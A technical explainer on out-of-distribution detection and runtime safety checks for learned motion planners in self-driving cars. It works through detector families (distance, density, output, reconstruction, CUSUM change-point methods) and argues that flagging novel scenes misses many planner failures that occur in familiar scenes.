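# Out-of-distribution detection and safety validation for learned motion planners in autonomous vehicles

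## Learned motion planners and what counts as a familiar input

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's own trajectory for the next few seconds, meaning its position and speed at each moment. Engineers traditionally wrote the planner's rules and cost functions by hand. A learned motion planner instead takes its behaviour from data, usually many hours of recorded human driving. This is attractive because good driving is hard to write down as a cost function. However, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues note in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that learned planners lack formal safety guarantees, which makes them hard to certify.

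The case for its safety therefore has to rest on evidence. Before release, engineers test the planner for failures. On the road, a second program can check the planner and switch to a safer behaviour, called the fallback, when something looks wrong. Both are called "safety validation", which causes some confusion. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the check made while driving, whereas the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) covers everything from the search for failures to runtime monitoring. Engineers need tests to estimate how often the planner will fail, and a runtime check to stop the car when it is about to turn into oncoming traffic.

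An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is one such runtime check. It gives each scene a novelty score, which measures how much the scene differs from the planner's training data, and flags the scene when the score passes a threshold. What the score can mean depends on the planner's inputs.

### One planning cycle

Many learned planners take as input a list of the cars, pedestrians and lanes that other software has already found, rather than camera images. Wang and colleagues write the scene as x = {E_E, E_A, E_O, E_M}, where the elements are the state of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the planner drives), the other moving road users, the static objects and the map. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) describes the inputs to PLUTO, a well-known learned planner. PLUTO represents each road user as a short history of positions, headings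 and velocities, with the size of its bounding box and a flag for whether the sensors had it in view. It represents each static obstacle with five numbers: two for position, one for heading and two for dimensions. Lanes are chains of points. A neural network called the scene encoder then turns these inputs into vectors, long lists of numbers that form the planner's internal or "latent" representation of the scene. Scenes that the network treats alike have vectors that lie close together, and some OOD detectors take their measurements in this vector space.

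The planner produces several candidate trajectories from the encoded scene, each with a probability. A car waiting to turn left across traffic might get "go now" at 0.55, "wait for the next gap" at 0.40 and "creep forward" at 0.05 (invented numbers). More than one of these can be good driving, so a scene doesn't have a single correct output the way a photograph of a cat has a correct label. The planner then picks the most probable candidate that respects the traffic constraints. In PLUTO, a rule-based stage simulates the candidates, scores them for comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, and combines that score with the network's confidence. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) left such a stage out of PlanTF, their planner in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, to measure the network alone.

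The car drives only the beginning of the chosen trajectory before a new one replaces it. PlanTF takes in at most 2 seconds of history and plans 8 seconds ahead. It was tested in nuPlan, a benchmark that combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator built on those recordings. Ten times a second for 15 seconds, a controller converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration, the simulator moves the car, and the planner receives a new scene. The car therefore follows each 8-second plan for about a tenth of a second. A planner that runs 20 times a second, the rate that Wang and colleagues assume, has 50 milliseconds per cycle for both planning and any runtime check.

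Planning is easy to confuse with motion prediction, which estimates what other road users will do. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, define prediction as a probability distribution over future states, given the observations of the last few seconds. PLUTO and PlanTF compute both at once, with similar machinery. But a forecast doesn't affect other drivers until somebody acts on it, whereas a plan changes the scene when the ego vehicle carries it out. If the ego vehicle edges into a gap, the driver behind may brake, and the record of what that driver did on an earlier day no longer applies. Checks that researchers built for predictors therefore may not work for planners.

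Some learned planners are part of an end-to-end system, which learns to turn sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and throttle commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. Many current systems keep internal maps, object lists and forecasts, and are end-to-end only in that engineers train all the parts towards the final driving behaviour. Whether the planner is a separate module affects which inputs are unfamiliar to it. Snow on an ordinary junction gives an end-to-end system an unfamiliar image, but a planner that starts from an object list doesn't receive the snow itself, only a list that may be ordinary or wrong.

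Most learned planners are trained by imitation learning, in which they practise reproducing what a human driver did in each recorded scene. *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) describes a simple version. The planner generates a fixed set of candidate paths, and the network gives each one a probability P. Training finds the candidate τ closest to the human's actual path, computes the loss −log P(τ), and adjusts the network to reduce it. The loss is 0.69 at P = 0.5 and 0.11 at P = 0.9. It has no term for safety, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on a harmless alternative or on a path into a parked van. Sonmez and colleagues list further weaknesses: the network can learn shortcuts, mistake a coincidence in the data for a cause, and meet conditions that the data lacked, not least because its own small errors carry the car into positions that no recorded driver was ever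 in. Reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns by trial and error in a simulator to maximise a reward, avoids some of these problems but needs a lot of computation and a carefully designed reward.

### Where the familiar ends

A scene is in-distribution, or familiar, if scenes of its kind are well represented in the planner's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they are rare or absent. The difficulty is deciding which scenes are of the same kind. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, calls the term OOD "often fuzzy" and finds no clear definition in the literature. In practice, each research group decides for itself which scenes count as OOD.

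One way to define a familiar input is by scenario type. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats urban streets, intersections and roundabouts as familiar because the training data contained them. It tests the planner on scenario types absent from that data, from separate map regions and at speeds up to 90 km/h. These scenarios differ enough from the training data that few people would dispute calling them unfamiliar.

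Wang, Zhou and colleagues define familiar inputs by frequency. They count the more common half of the 73 scenario types in the nuPlan recordings as familiar, which covers 95% of the data. They count the rarer half as OOD and exclude it from training. This is a reasonable way to get labels, but the cutoff at one half is a convention. Counting the most common 60% of types as familiar would move several types out of the OOD group.

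Geography is another way to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on nuPlan, without further training, on 1,182 scenes, many crowded with pedestrians and cyclists, from San Francisco and four German cities. Overall scores of imitation-based planners fell by up to 76%. But scores do not always fall much in a new city. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner on Las Vegas alone, where it scored 0.57 out of 1 in simulated driving with reactive traffic. It scored 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

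The ego vehicle's own state can also be unfamiliar. In another set of tests, on otherwise ordinary roads, Canevaro and colleagues added random noise to the acceleration and steering commands, which pushed the car into positions and headings that careful drivers seldom produce.

A detector in a moving car has no label for the scene in front of it, so it needs a definition of OOD that it can compute, usually one based on density. The survey on knowledge-augmented learning defines a data point as OOD if p(x, y) < ε, meaning that its probability under the training distribution is below some small number ε. Wang, Zhou and colleagues estimate such a density over the encoder's vectors. Density can distinguish between scenes of the same type. A left turn with a fire engine coming up the wrong lane is still a left turn, but its vector may lie far from those of all the left turns in training. However,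 someone has to choose ε, and the density depends on what information about the scene the encoder kept. The detector's definition can also differ from the one used to label the test data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues score scenes by density but evaluate the scores against labels based on frequency, so some of the measured error may reflect a difference between the two definitions.

All of these lines differ from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Under the standard SAE J3016, quoted in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), an ODD includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Because people write the ODD, while the training data contains only what the recording cars happened to meet, a scene can easily lie inside the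 ODD and still be unfamiliar. For example, nuPlan leaves out night drives and heavy rain, so night scenes would be unfamiliar to a planner trained only on nuPlan, even if the company that trained it declared night driving part of the ODD. The rare scenario types that Wang, Zhou and colleagues label OOD, such as driving through a drop-off area without stopping, also belong in any sensible ODD for the four cities in the data, since they come from the same cities as the common types.

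More careful documentation will not close this gap because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes, nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. A map, a clock and a rain sensor can do much to confirm that the car is inside its ODD, but they cannot show whether the planner's training data included anything like the current scene. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, therefore treat detecting OOD data as necessary for safety assurance throughout a system's life.

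### Three ways to run a test

An open-loop test compares the planned trajectory with the recorded one but never executes it. The ego vehicle stays on the human's recorded path regardless of the plan, so errors cannot build up. In a closed-loop test, the simulator executes the plan, which changes the planner's next input. Closed-loop tests are non-reactive if the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A recorded car may then drive into an ego vehicle that braked earlier than the human did. In a reactive test, other road users respond to the ego vehicle. nuPlan's reactive cars follow the centre of their lane and use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to set their speed by the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its pedestrians and cyclists replay the recording even in this mode, because their behaviour is hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-driven cars with learned ones.

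The choice of mode can reverse the ranking of planners. In the nuPlan paper, the learned planner UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop, against 0.30 for a planner that follows the IDM rule. In closed loop with reactive traffic, the IDM planner scored 0.76 and UrbanDriver 0.67. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that the IDM planner may benefit from simulated traffic that follows the same rule, but it also scored higher against replayed traffic, 0.73 to 0.68. Cheng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of their own network. The version that received the ego vehicle's past motion scored 90.3 out of 100 in open loop and 61.0 in non-reactive closed loop, while the version that received only the current position and heading scored 81.1 and 86.0. Closeness to a human's path is therefore weak evidence of safe driving even in simulation, and how well any of the modes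 predicts behaviour on real roads is a separate question.

Besides nuPlan, two other test environments are often used, nuScenes and CARLA. nuScenes is a dataset of recorded drives, commonly used for open-loop tests. For example, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports the distance in metres between planned and recorded positions on nuScenes, along with a collision rate. CARLA is a graphical simulator that became the standard closed-loop test for end-to-end systems because it renders its own camera images, although its maps and traffic are less realistic than recorded ones.

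### Scoring a detector

Two metrics describe how well a detector separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a detector gives five familiar scenes novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five unfamiliar scenes scores of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The unfamiliar scenes with scores 5 and 6 each score higher than four familiar scenes and lower than the one at 7, while the other three score higher than all five. The unfamiliar scene therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

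FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar scenes that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar scenes. With only five familiar scenes, 95% in practice means all five, so the threshold has to be above 7. The detector then also accepts the unfamiliar scenes at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

So a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can miss two unfamiliar scenes in five because of a single odd familiar scene, the one at 7. Without that scene, the separation would be perfect. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a car has to run with one, so FPR95 is more informative for a runtime check. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reverse the measure for a failure monitor, which predicts whether the planner's decision will be wrong or unsafe, however familiar the scene is. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the violations, and FPR95 is then the share of harmless decisions that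 set off the alarm.

An OOD detector with a 95% threshold also flags one in twenty scenes in familiar traffic, by definition. At 20 planning cycles a second, that averages one false alarm per second, though the alarms would come in bursts because successive scenes are nearly identical.

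## How an out-of-distribution detector scores a traffic scene

An OOD detector first summarises the scene as features, which can be a few numbers or a few hundred, and then computes a novelty score from them. Engineers set the threshold for the score beforehand, using familiar scenes. The main families of detector differ in how they compute the score.

### A worked example

The simplest features are quantities that an engineer picks by hand. Suppose that familiar scenes average 8 nearby cars, with a standard deviation of 3, and an ego speed of 9 m/s, also with a standard deviation of 3, and that the two are uncorrelated (invented numbers). For a scene with n cars and speed v, one natural score is

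d² = ((n − 8) / 3)² + ((v − 9) / 3)²

A junction with 12 cars at 5 m/s differs from the average by 4 cars and 4 m/s, so d² = 1.78 + 1.78 = 3.56. A nearly empty road with 1 car at 18 m/s gives 5.44 + 9 = 14.4. With a threshold of 5.99, the detector accepts the junction and flags the nearly empty road. The score only measures how unusual a scene is, so the road scores higher even though many drivers would call the junction harder.

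The threshold is 5.99 because, if both features follow a bell curve, 95% of familiar scenes have a d² below that value. The share of familiar scenes with a d² above any value t is then e^(−t/2), so about 17% are more unusual than the junction, and fewer than one in a thousand are more unusual than the empty road.

This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the list of features, μ is their average over familiar scenes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. How they vary together matters in traffic because cars slow down as roads fill up. If the correlation between car count and speed is −0.6 rather than zero, the junction's score falls from 3.56 to 2.2. The score of a scene with 12 cars at 13 m/s rises from 3.56 to 8.9, and the detector flags it because that count and speed seldom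 occur together, though each is common on its own.

### Setting the threshold

Real features rarely follow a bell curve, so engineers usually set the threshold from data. They run the detector on familiar scenes that were not used to fit it and choose the score that 95% of those scenes fall at or below. With 1,000 scenes, that is the 950th lowest score. These scenes should come from different drives than the fitting data, because neighbouring frames of one drive are nearly identical. If the two sets share drives, the scores and the threshold come out too low, and the detector raises more false alarms on the road than its designers expected.

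This procedure needs no examples of unfamiliar scenes, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what they will look like. But it lets engineers control only the false alarms, and how many unfamiliar scenes the detector misses depends on what the car later encounters.

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) applied Mahalanobis distance to networks that label the pixels of street images, and found that stricter thresholds cut errors but rejected more of the output. Published scores can obscure the choice of threshold. *AD4AD* (2026), a benchmark of visual anomaly detectors for driving, reports an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, at whichever threshold works best on the test set. Nobody can choose a threshold that way for a car on the road, so such a score is an upper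 limit.

### Scores from the network's output

Output-based detectors use numbers that the network computes anyway. A classifier's last layer gives each class k a raw number s_k, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector uses 1 − max p_k as its novelty score, on the assumption that the network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It needs only the trained network. In a planner, the candidate trajectories take the place of classes. The left turn described earlier, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, would score 0.45, which is high even though waiting for a gap is routine.

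The opposite error is more dangerous. Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so the network has to divide them among its candidates even when none of them suits the scene. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, point out that a classifier's probability is conditional on the input being familiar. The chance that the answer is right then has a lower bound:

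P(right | x) ≥ P(right | x, familiar) × P(familiar | x)

If the network is 95% confident in its prediction for a scene that has only a 10% chance of being familiar, the prediction is guaranteed only a 9.5% chance of being correct (0.95 × 0.10). The softmax output gives the network's confidence but does not estimate how likely the scene is to be familiar.

Energy scores are meant to recover some of the missing information. The energy of an input is E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(s_k), and inputs with higher energy are treated as more novel. If one scene has logits of 12, 9 and 8 and another has logits of 4, 1 and 0, the differences between the logits are the same, so the top probability is 0.94 in both. But the energies are −12.1 and −4.1, so the detector scores the second scene as much more novel. This works only if the network tends to produce larger logits for familiar inputs. The standard training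 loss doesn't require it to, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

Output scores seem better suited to catching a network's errors on familiar inputs than to detecting unfamiliar ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), a large comparison on image classifiers, found them best at catching misclassified images that resembled the training data. When images differed strongly from that data, scores based on the geometry of the features outperformed them on convolutional networks, a common design for images.

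### Scores from distances

Distance-based detectors usually work on the vectors from the network's encoder instead of hand-picked features. For Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training data through the encoder once and store the average and covariance matrix of those vectors. If each vector has 128 numbers, the matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, and estimating them well takes a lot of data.

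Long vectors cause a second problem: the detector can miss one very unusual feature when the many others are ordinary. In two dimensions, a scene that is 4 standard deviations out on one feature scores at least 16, well above the 95% threshold of 5.99. In 128 dimensions, familiar scenes score 128 on average and the 95% threshold is about 155. A scene that is 4 standard deviations out on one feature and ordinary on the other 127 scores about 143, so the detector accepts it.

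A nearest-neighbour detector scores a scene by the distance from its vector to the k-th closest vector in the training data, ‖z − z_(k)‖. A scene therefore counts as familiar if the planner has trained on a few others like it, even if familiar scenes don't form a single cluster. The detector has to store the training vectors, and one per second from nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving would make 4.6 million, or about 2.4 gigabytes at 128 numbers each. The car would have to search them within its 50 milliseconds per planning cycle, so in practice it would need a smaller sample or an approximate search.

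Neither kind of distance can capture information missing from the features. PLUTO's object list, for example, has no field for flashing lights. A fire engine with its lights flashing therefore produces the same entry as one without, and a detector that uses only this list must give both the same score.

### Scores from probability density

Density-based detectors estimate the probability density p(z) of a scene's feature vector z among familiar scenes and use −log p(z) as the novelty score. Suppose the training data is half city scenes, with about 14 cars at 6 m/s, and half motorway scenes, with about 4 cars at 28 m/s. The average is then 9 cars at 17 m/s, but the data may contain hardly any scenes like that. A single Mahalanobis distance, measured from this average, would still rate such a scene as the most familiar.

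A Gaussian mixture avoids the mistake by fitting several clouds: p(z) = Σ_k π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k), where π_k is the share of scenes in cloud k and N is the bell-curve density. The designer has to choose the number of clouds. If there are too few, the detector accepts scenes that fall in the gaps between groups of training scenes, and if there are too many, each cloud has little data to fit.

A normalizing flow is more flexible. It is a neural network f that learns to reshape the data into one standard bell curve through steps that it can reverse. The density is then

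log p(z) = log N(f(z); 0, I) + log |det J_f(z)|

The first term measures how central the reshaped point is. The second term, where J_f is the matrix of the network's derivatives, corrects for how much the network stretched or squeezed the space around that point. A flow needs its own training run. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use a related technique, flow matching, for planners.

Deep density models can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than the data they learned from. In the standard example, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rates photographs of house numbers as more likely. Part of the reason is that samples can be rare near a point of high density. A standard normal distribution in 128 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 11 units away, because there is far more volume at that distance. A simple input can therefore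 lie closer to the centre than any training example. A sensor fault that empties the object list might produce such an input, and a density detector could then rate the scene as very familiar.

The problem is best known from models that work on raw pixels, and the choice of features matters. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, estimated density over the features of large pretrained vision networks. Their method detected both fog and unseen objects such as animals, and outperformed earlier detectors. It also identified images likely to cause errors in later perception tasks, which is more useful than detecting novelty alone, although these tasks did not include planning.

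### Scores from reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input x to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − D(E(x))‖², where E is the half that compresses and D is the half that rebuilds. Because the autoencoder is trained only on familiar scenes, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. It must be trained separately from the network it monitors, but on the same data.

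Pohland and Tomlin convert an autoencoder's reconstruction error into a probability that an image is familiar. They trained the autoencoder on images from a simulated moon, where a rover's vision network had learned to recognise craters and rough ground. They then measured the error on held-out familiar images and fitted a bell curve for each terrain class, which they used to convert the error of a new image into a probability. They multiplied this probability by the vision network's confidence to get a competency score between 0 and 1. Most images with astronauts or man-made obstacles, which were absent from training, scored below 0.3, while nearly all familiar images that the network classified correctly scored close to 1. The AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images was nearly 1. These results may not carry over to city streets, where the background is busier and an unfamiliar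 object stands out less than an astronaut on bare lunar ground.

A detector that scores scenes by reconstruction error can miss an unfamiliar scene that is easy to rebuild, such as an empty road of an unusual shape, and flag a familiar one that is hard to rebuild, such as a crowded junction. A very capable autoencoder may also have learned to copy any input, including scenes unlike any in its training data.

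### Why planners are harder than image classifiers

Most of these methods were made for image classifiers, where novelty has a fairly clear meaning. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes OOD samples as those that belong to none of the training categories. A Mahalanobis detector for a classifier typically fits a separate average for each class and measures the distance to the nearest one. Because a planner has no classes, its designer has to treat all the training data as one group, find clusters automatically, or use scenario labels such as those in nuPlan.

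Covariate shift is also awkward to define for a planner. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in the inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and correct labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a vision network trained by day and used at night, when the correct label for a car is still "car". For a planner, the correct answer can change while the input stays the same. On a wet road, the ego vehicle needs a longer gap to the car ahead, but the object list may look the same as on a dry one, in which case a detector that sees only that list can't detect the shift.

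Traffic scenes also have a structure that images lack. A scene may contain three road users or forty, so the detector has to handle lists of any length and give the same score whatever their order. A change that matters a great deal can also be numerically small. For example, moving a pedestrian one metre from the kerb into the lane barely changes a vector that describes the whole scene. Wang and colleagues' survey of motion prediction lists several other input formats, including point clouds and occupancy grids, which divide the road into free and occupied cells. A detector designed for one format may need redesigning for another.

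One scene allows many correct trajectories, so a planner that divides its probability between passing a cyclist now and passing in five seconds may be right. This makes output-based scores hard to interpret. It also makes detectors hard to evaluate, because a plan that differs from the human's recorded path isn't necessarily wrong.

### Comparing the families on driving images

A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors came from four families: distance-based, density-based, reconstruction-based, and those built on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to spot the fakes. The researchers created the unfamiliar images automatically, using three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which alter an image to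 mislead a network. They measured AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 at five thresholds, and running time.

Distance-based detectors performed best overall, and consistently so across datasets and types of change. Density-based detectors performed nearly as well. Reconstruction-based and adversarial-network detectors varied more and became less reliable under adversarial and complex changes. These results are decent evidence for choosing a distance-based or density-based detector to detect fog or tampering in a camera image.

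The benchmark is much weaker evidence about planners. It counted an image as OOD if somebody had altered it, whether or not the change would lead to a bad manoeuvre. It would count an ordinary image of a dense junction as familiar even if the planner turned into oncoming traffic there, and would credit a detector for accepting it. The inputs were also images rather than object lists, so even the ranking of the families may not hold for a planner that never receives an image.

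Rankings of out-of-distribution detectors are fragile. Yang, Wang and colleagues built OpenOOD, a common benchmark, because the lack of one had often led to unfair comparisons.

### Detecting a change over time

All the scores so far treat each moment separately, but a car receives a sequence of scenes, and a run of slightly odd ones can be more informative than any single one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a stuck engine command or delayed observations, partway through flights in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. Detectors that used time-series features reached an average AUROC of 0.84, against 0.73 for a density estimate and 0.65 for Mahalanobis distance. Delayed observations illustrate why, since each one is a genuine earlier reading and may look normal by itself.

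Statisticians treat this as change-point detection: a stream of numbers follows one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to notice soon without too many false alarms. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to motion prediction. Their stream consists of prediction errors, ε_t, such as the average distance in metres between another vehicle's predicted and actual positions. They use a classical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

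W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log[g(ε_t) / f(ε_t)])

Here f is the distribution of errors in familiar scenes, and g is the distribution in unfamiliar ones. An error more typical of unfamiliar scenes raises W, and one more typical of familiar scenes lowers it, but never below zero. The detector triggers an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

If errors average 2 metres in familiar scenes and 4 metres in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in both, the logarithm simplifies to 2ε − 6. A single error of 5 metres raises W to 4, which is below a threshold of 7, and two normal errors of 2 metres bring it back to zero. Four errors of 4 metres in a row raise W to 2, 4, 6 and then 8, which passes the threshold. In this example, CUSUM raises an alarm after a run of bad forecasts but not after an isolated one.

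Guo and colleagues tested two predictors on three datasets of recorded traffic. To create OOD scenes, they slightly shifted one frame of another vehicle's past positions, keeping the motion physically plausible. Even this small change raised one predictor's average error on the ApolloScape dataset from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. In an illustrative run, the change came at step 490 and W passed the threshold of 7 at step 504, a delay of 14 samples. Over 10,000 trials per method, with every method set to the same average time between false alarms, the delays on ApolloScape were:

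| Method | Knowledge of the error distributions | Delay in samples |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Full shape before and after the change | 3 |
| CUSUM | Full shape before, mean and variance after | 5 |
| CUSUM | Mean and variance before and after | 8 |
| Z-score | Recent average and spread only | 15 |
| Chi-square test | Distributions before and after | 50 |

The delay of 3 samples is optimistic because it assumes that engineers know g, the distribution of errors in unfamiliar scenes, which they would need to have collected such scenes to estimate. When g is unknown, Guo and colleagues replace it with a copy of f, the distribution in familiar scenes, shifted up by a fixed amount κ, the smallest shift worth detecting. In their test with a true shift of 2.5, the detector worked with κ = 1 and failed with κ = 5 or 10, so it is safer to set κ too low than too high.

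In theory, CUSUM also guarantees an average of at least e^b samples between false alarms, where b is the threshold. For b = 7, that is about 1,100 samples, or just under two minutes at ten samples a second. Raising this minimum average to ten hours takes a threshold of 12.8, which makes detection take almost twice as long. That is a good trade, but the theory assumes that successive errors are independent, which isn't true for forecasts of the same car.

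The table doesn't include a further delay: a forecast of the next six frames can't be fully scored until those frames have passed. The car could compare the first predicted positions sooner, but early errors are often small. The method also needs a true outcome to compare with each prediction. The car can observe where other vehicles went, but it has no record of the trajectory that it should have taken itself. CUSUM on prediction errors can therefore monitor the forecasts of a planner such as PLUTO, but not directly its choice of trajectory.

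Prediction errors on familiar data also vary by location. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that these errors fall into a low group and a high group, with the high group making up between 5.9% and 42.3% of errors, depending on the predictor and the dataset. On motorways, errors mostly stayed low, with occasional high spells during lane changes and merges. At city intersections, they switched between the two groups often and abruptly. The number of road users, their speeds and the map did not reliably indicate a switch.

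A single threshold therefore suits either the city or the motorway, but not both. Guo and Su's method, Mode-Aware CUSUM, assigns each new error to the more likely group and adjusts the threshold to the recent spread within that group. They report faster detection and fewer false alarms than with non-adaptive methods. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presents a follow-up method that also tracks these hidden groups and needs no prior knowledge of the errors after the change. However, a detector with an adaptive threshold can classify large forecasting errors in dense city traffic as normal, because the predictor also made large errors on the familiar data used to set up the detector.

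## Why a familiar input can still be unsafe

When an OOD detector accepts a scene, this shows at most that the scene resembles the planner's training data. Treating the scene as safe also assumes that the planner drives well wherever it had plenty of training examples. This assumption is reasonable on average, because learned systems tend to do better near their training data. But a runtime check has to judge individual scenes, and a planner that drives well on average can still drive badly in a particular scene.

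Bayes' rule shows what is missing. The detector estimates p(x), which is how common scenes like x are. A safety check needs P(failure | x), the chance that the planner fails in x:

P(failure | x) = P(failure) × p(x | failure) / p(x)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure in a scene x is p(x | failure) P(failure) / p(x). Rare scenes look riskier because p(x) is in the denominator, but the risk also depends on p(x | failure), how common such scenes are among the planner's failures, which an OOD detector does not estimate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that left turns across traffic make up 4% of driving and 12% of failures. They are then three times as risky as the average scene, although any sensible detector would rate them as familiar. If failures were spread over scenes in the same proportions as driving, the two densities would cancel, every scene would be equally risky, and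 the novelty score would carry no information about failure.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Even a detector that separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones perfectly makes two kinds of mistake as a safety check:

| | Planner's decision is good | Planner's decision is wrong or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | No alarm, correctly | Missed failure |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | False alarm | Failure caught |

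In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction for neural networks in general. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and argue that a runtime monitor should reject inputs outside that scope, whether or not they are novel. Missed failures reduce safety, while false alarms reduce availability, the system's readiness to do its job. A car that stops at every oddly shaped but empty junction is of little use, and unnecessary stops can also be hazardous.

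Detectors in robotics commonly raise false alarms on harmless novelty. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested robots that had learned tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a rope. They made some runs unfamiliar by changing the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope, and the robots often still completed the task. One detector, which measured only how far the camera features lay from clusters of familiar ones, raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

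### Where the failures are

How much the missed failures matter depends on how common unfamiliar scenes are. Suppose 95% of scenes are familiar and the planner fails in 1% of them, while 5% are unfamiliar and it fails in 5% of those (invented numbers). In 10,000 scenes:

| | Scenes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 95 |
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 25 |

Of the 120 failures, 95 (79%) occur in familiar scenes, and a perfect OOD detector misses all 95. It raises 500 alarms to catch the other 25, so 95% of its alarms are false.

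More generally, let q be the share of familiar scenes and r the number of times more often the planner fails in unfamiliar ones. The share of failures that a perfect OOD detector catches is

(1 − q) r / [(1 − q) r + q]

Unfamiliar scenes account for half the failures when r = q / (1 − q), which is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The planner would have to fail in 19% of unfamiliar scenes to reach that point. Even if it failed in all of them, the detector would miss the 95 failures in familiar scenes, or 16% of the total.

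By the same formula, a novelty detector can catch a larger share of a planner's remaining failures as the planner improves in familiar scenes. If engineers cut the failure rate in familiar scenes from 1% to 0.1% and the rate in unfamiliar scenes stays at 5%, r rises to 50 and the detector catches 72% of failures.

In practice, r depends on the kind of novelty. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) trained a motion predictor on dry-weather driving in Moscow and tested it in other cities and in rain and snow. Its average error rose from 1.03 to 1.23 metres, a factor of 1.2. That is far below 19, although it measures average forecasting error rather than failure rate. Other shifts degrade performance more, such as the move from nuPlan's cities to crowded streets in San Francisco and Germany.

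### What a perfect detector misses on images

Guérin and colleagues measured the problem with image classifiers, where researchers know which images are unfamiliar and which ones the network gets wrong. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes of object, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks. Using two network designs for each pair gave 54 tests. They then used the true labels to simulate a detector that perfectly separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

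In most of the tests with new classes, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks. For a planner, the share missed would probably be higher than 7%. A classifier has no correct label for an object of a new class, so every unfamiliar image in the new-class tests counted as an error, and the detector caught them all. A planner drives many unfamiliar scenes well, so flagging those scenes catches no errors. Such benchmarks also tend to contain a far larger share of unfamiliar inputs than ordinary driving does.

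Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently when the goal was to detect errors rather than novelty. The best novelty detectors were not reliably the best error detectors, so OOD benchmark results are a poor basis for choosing a car's monitor.

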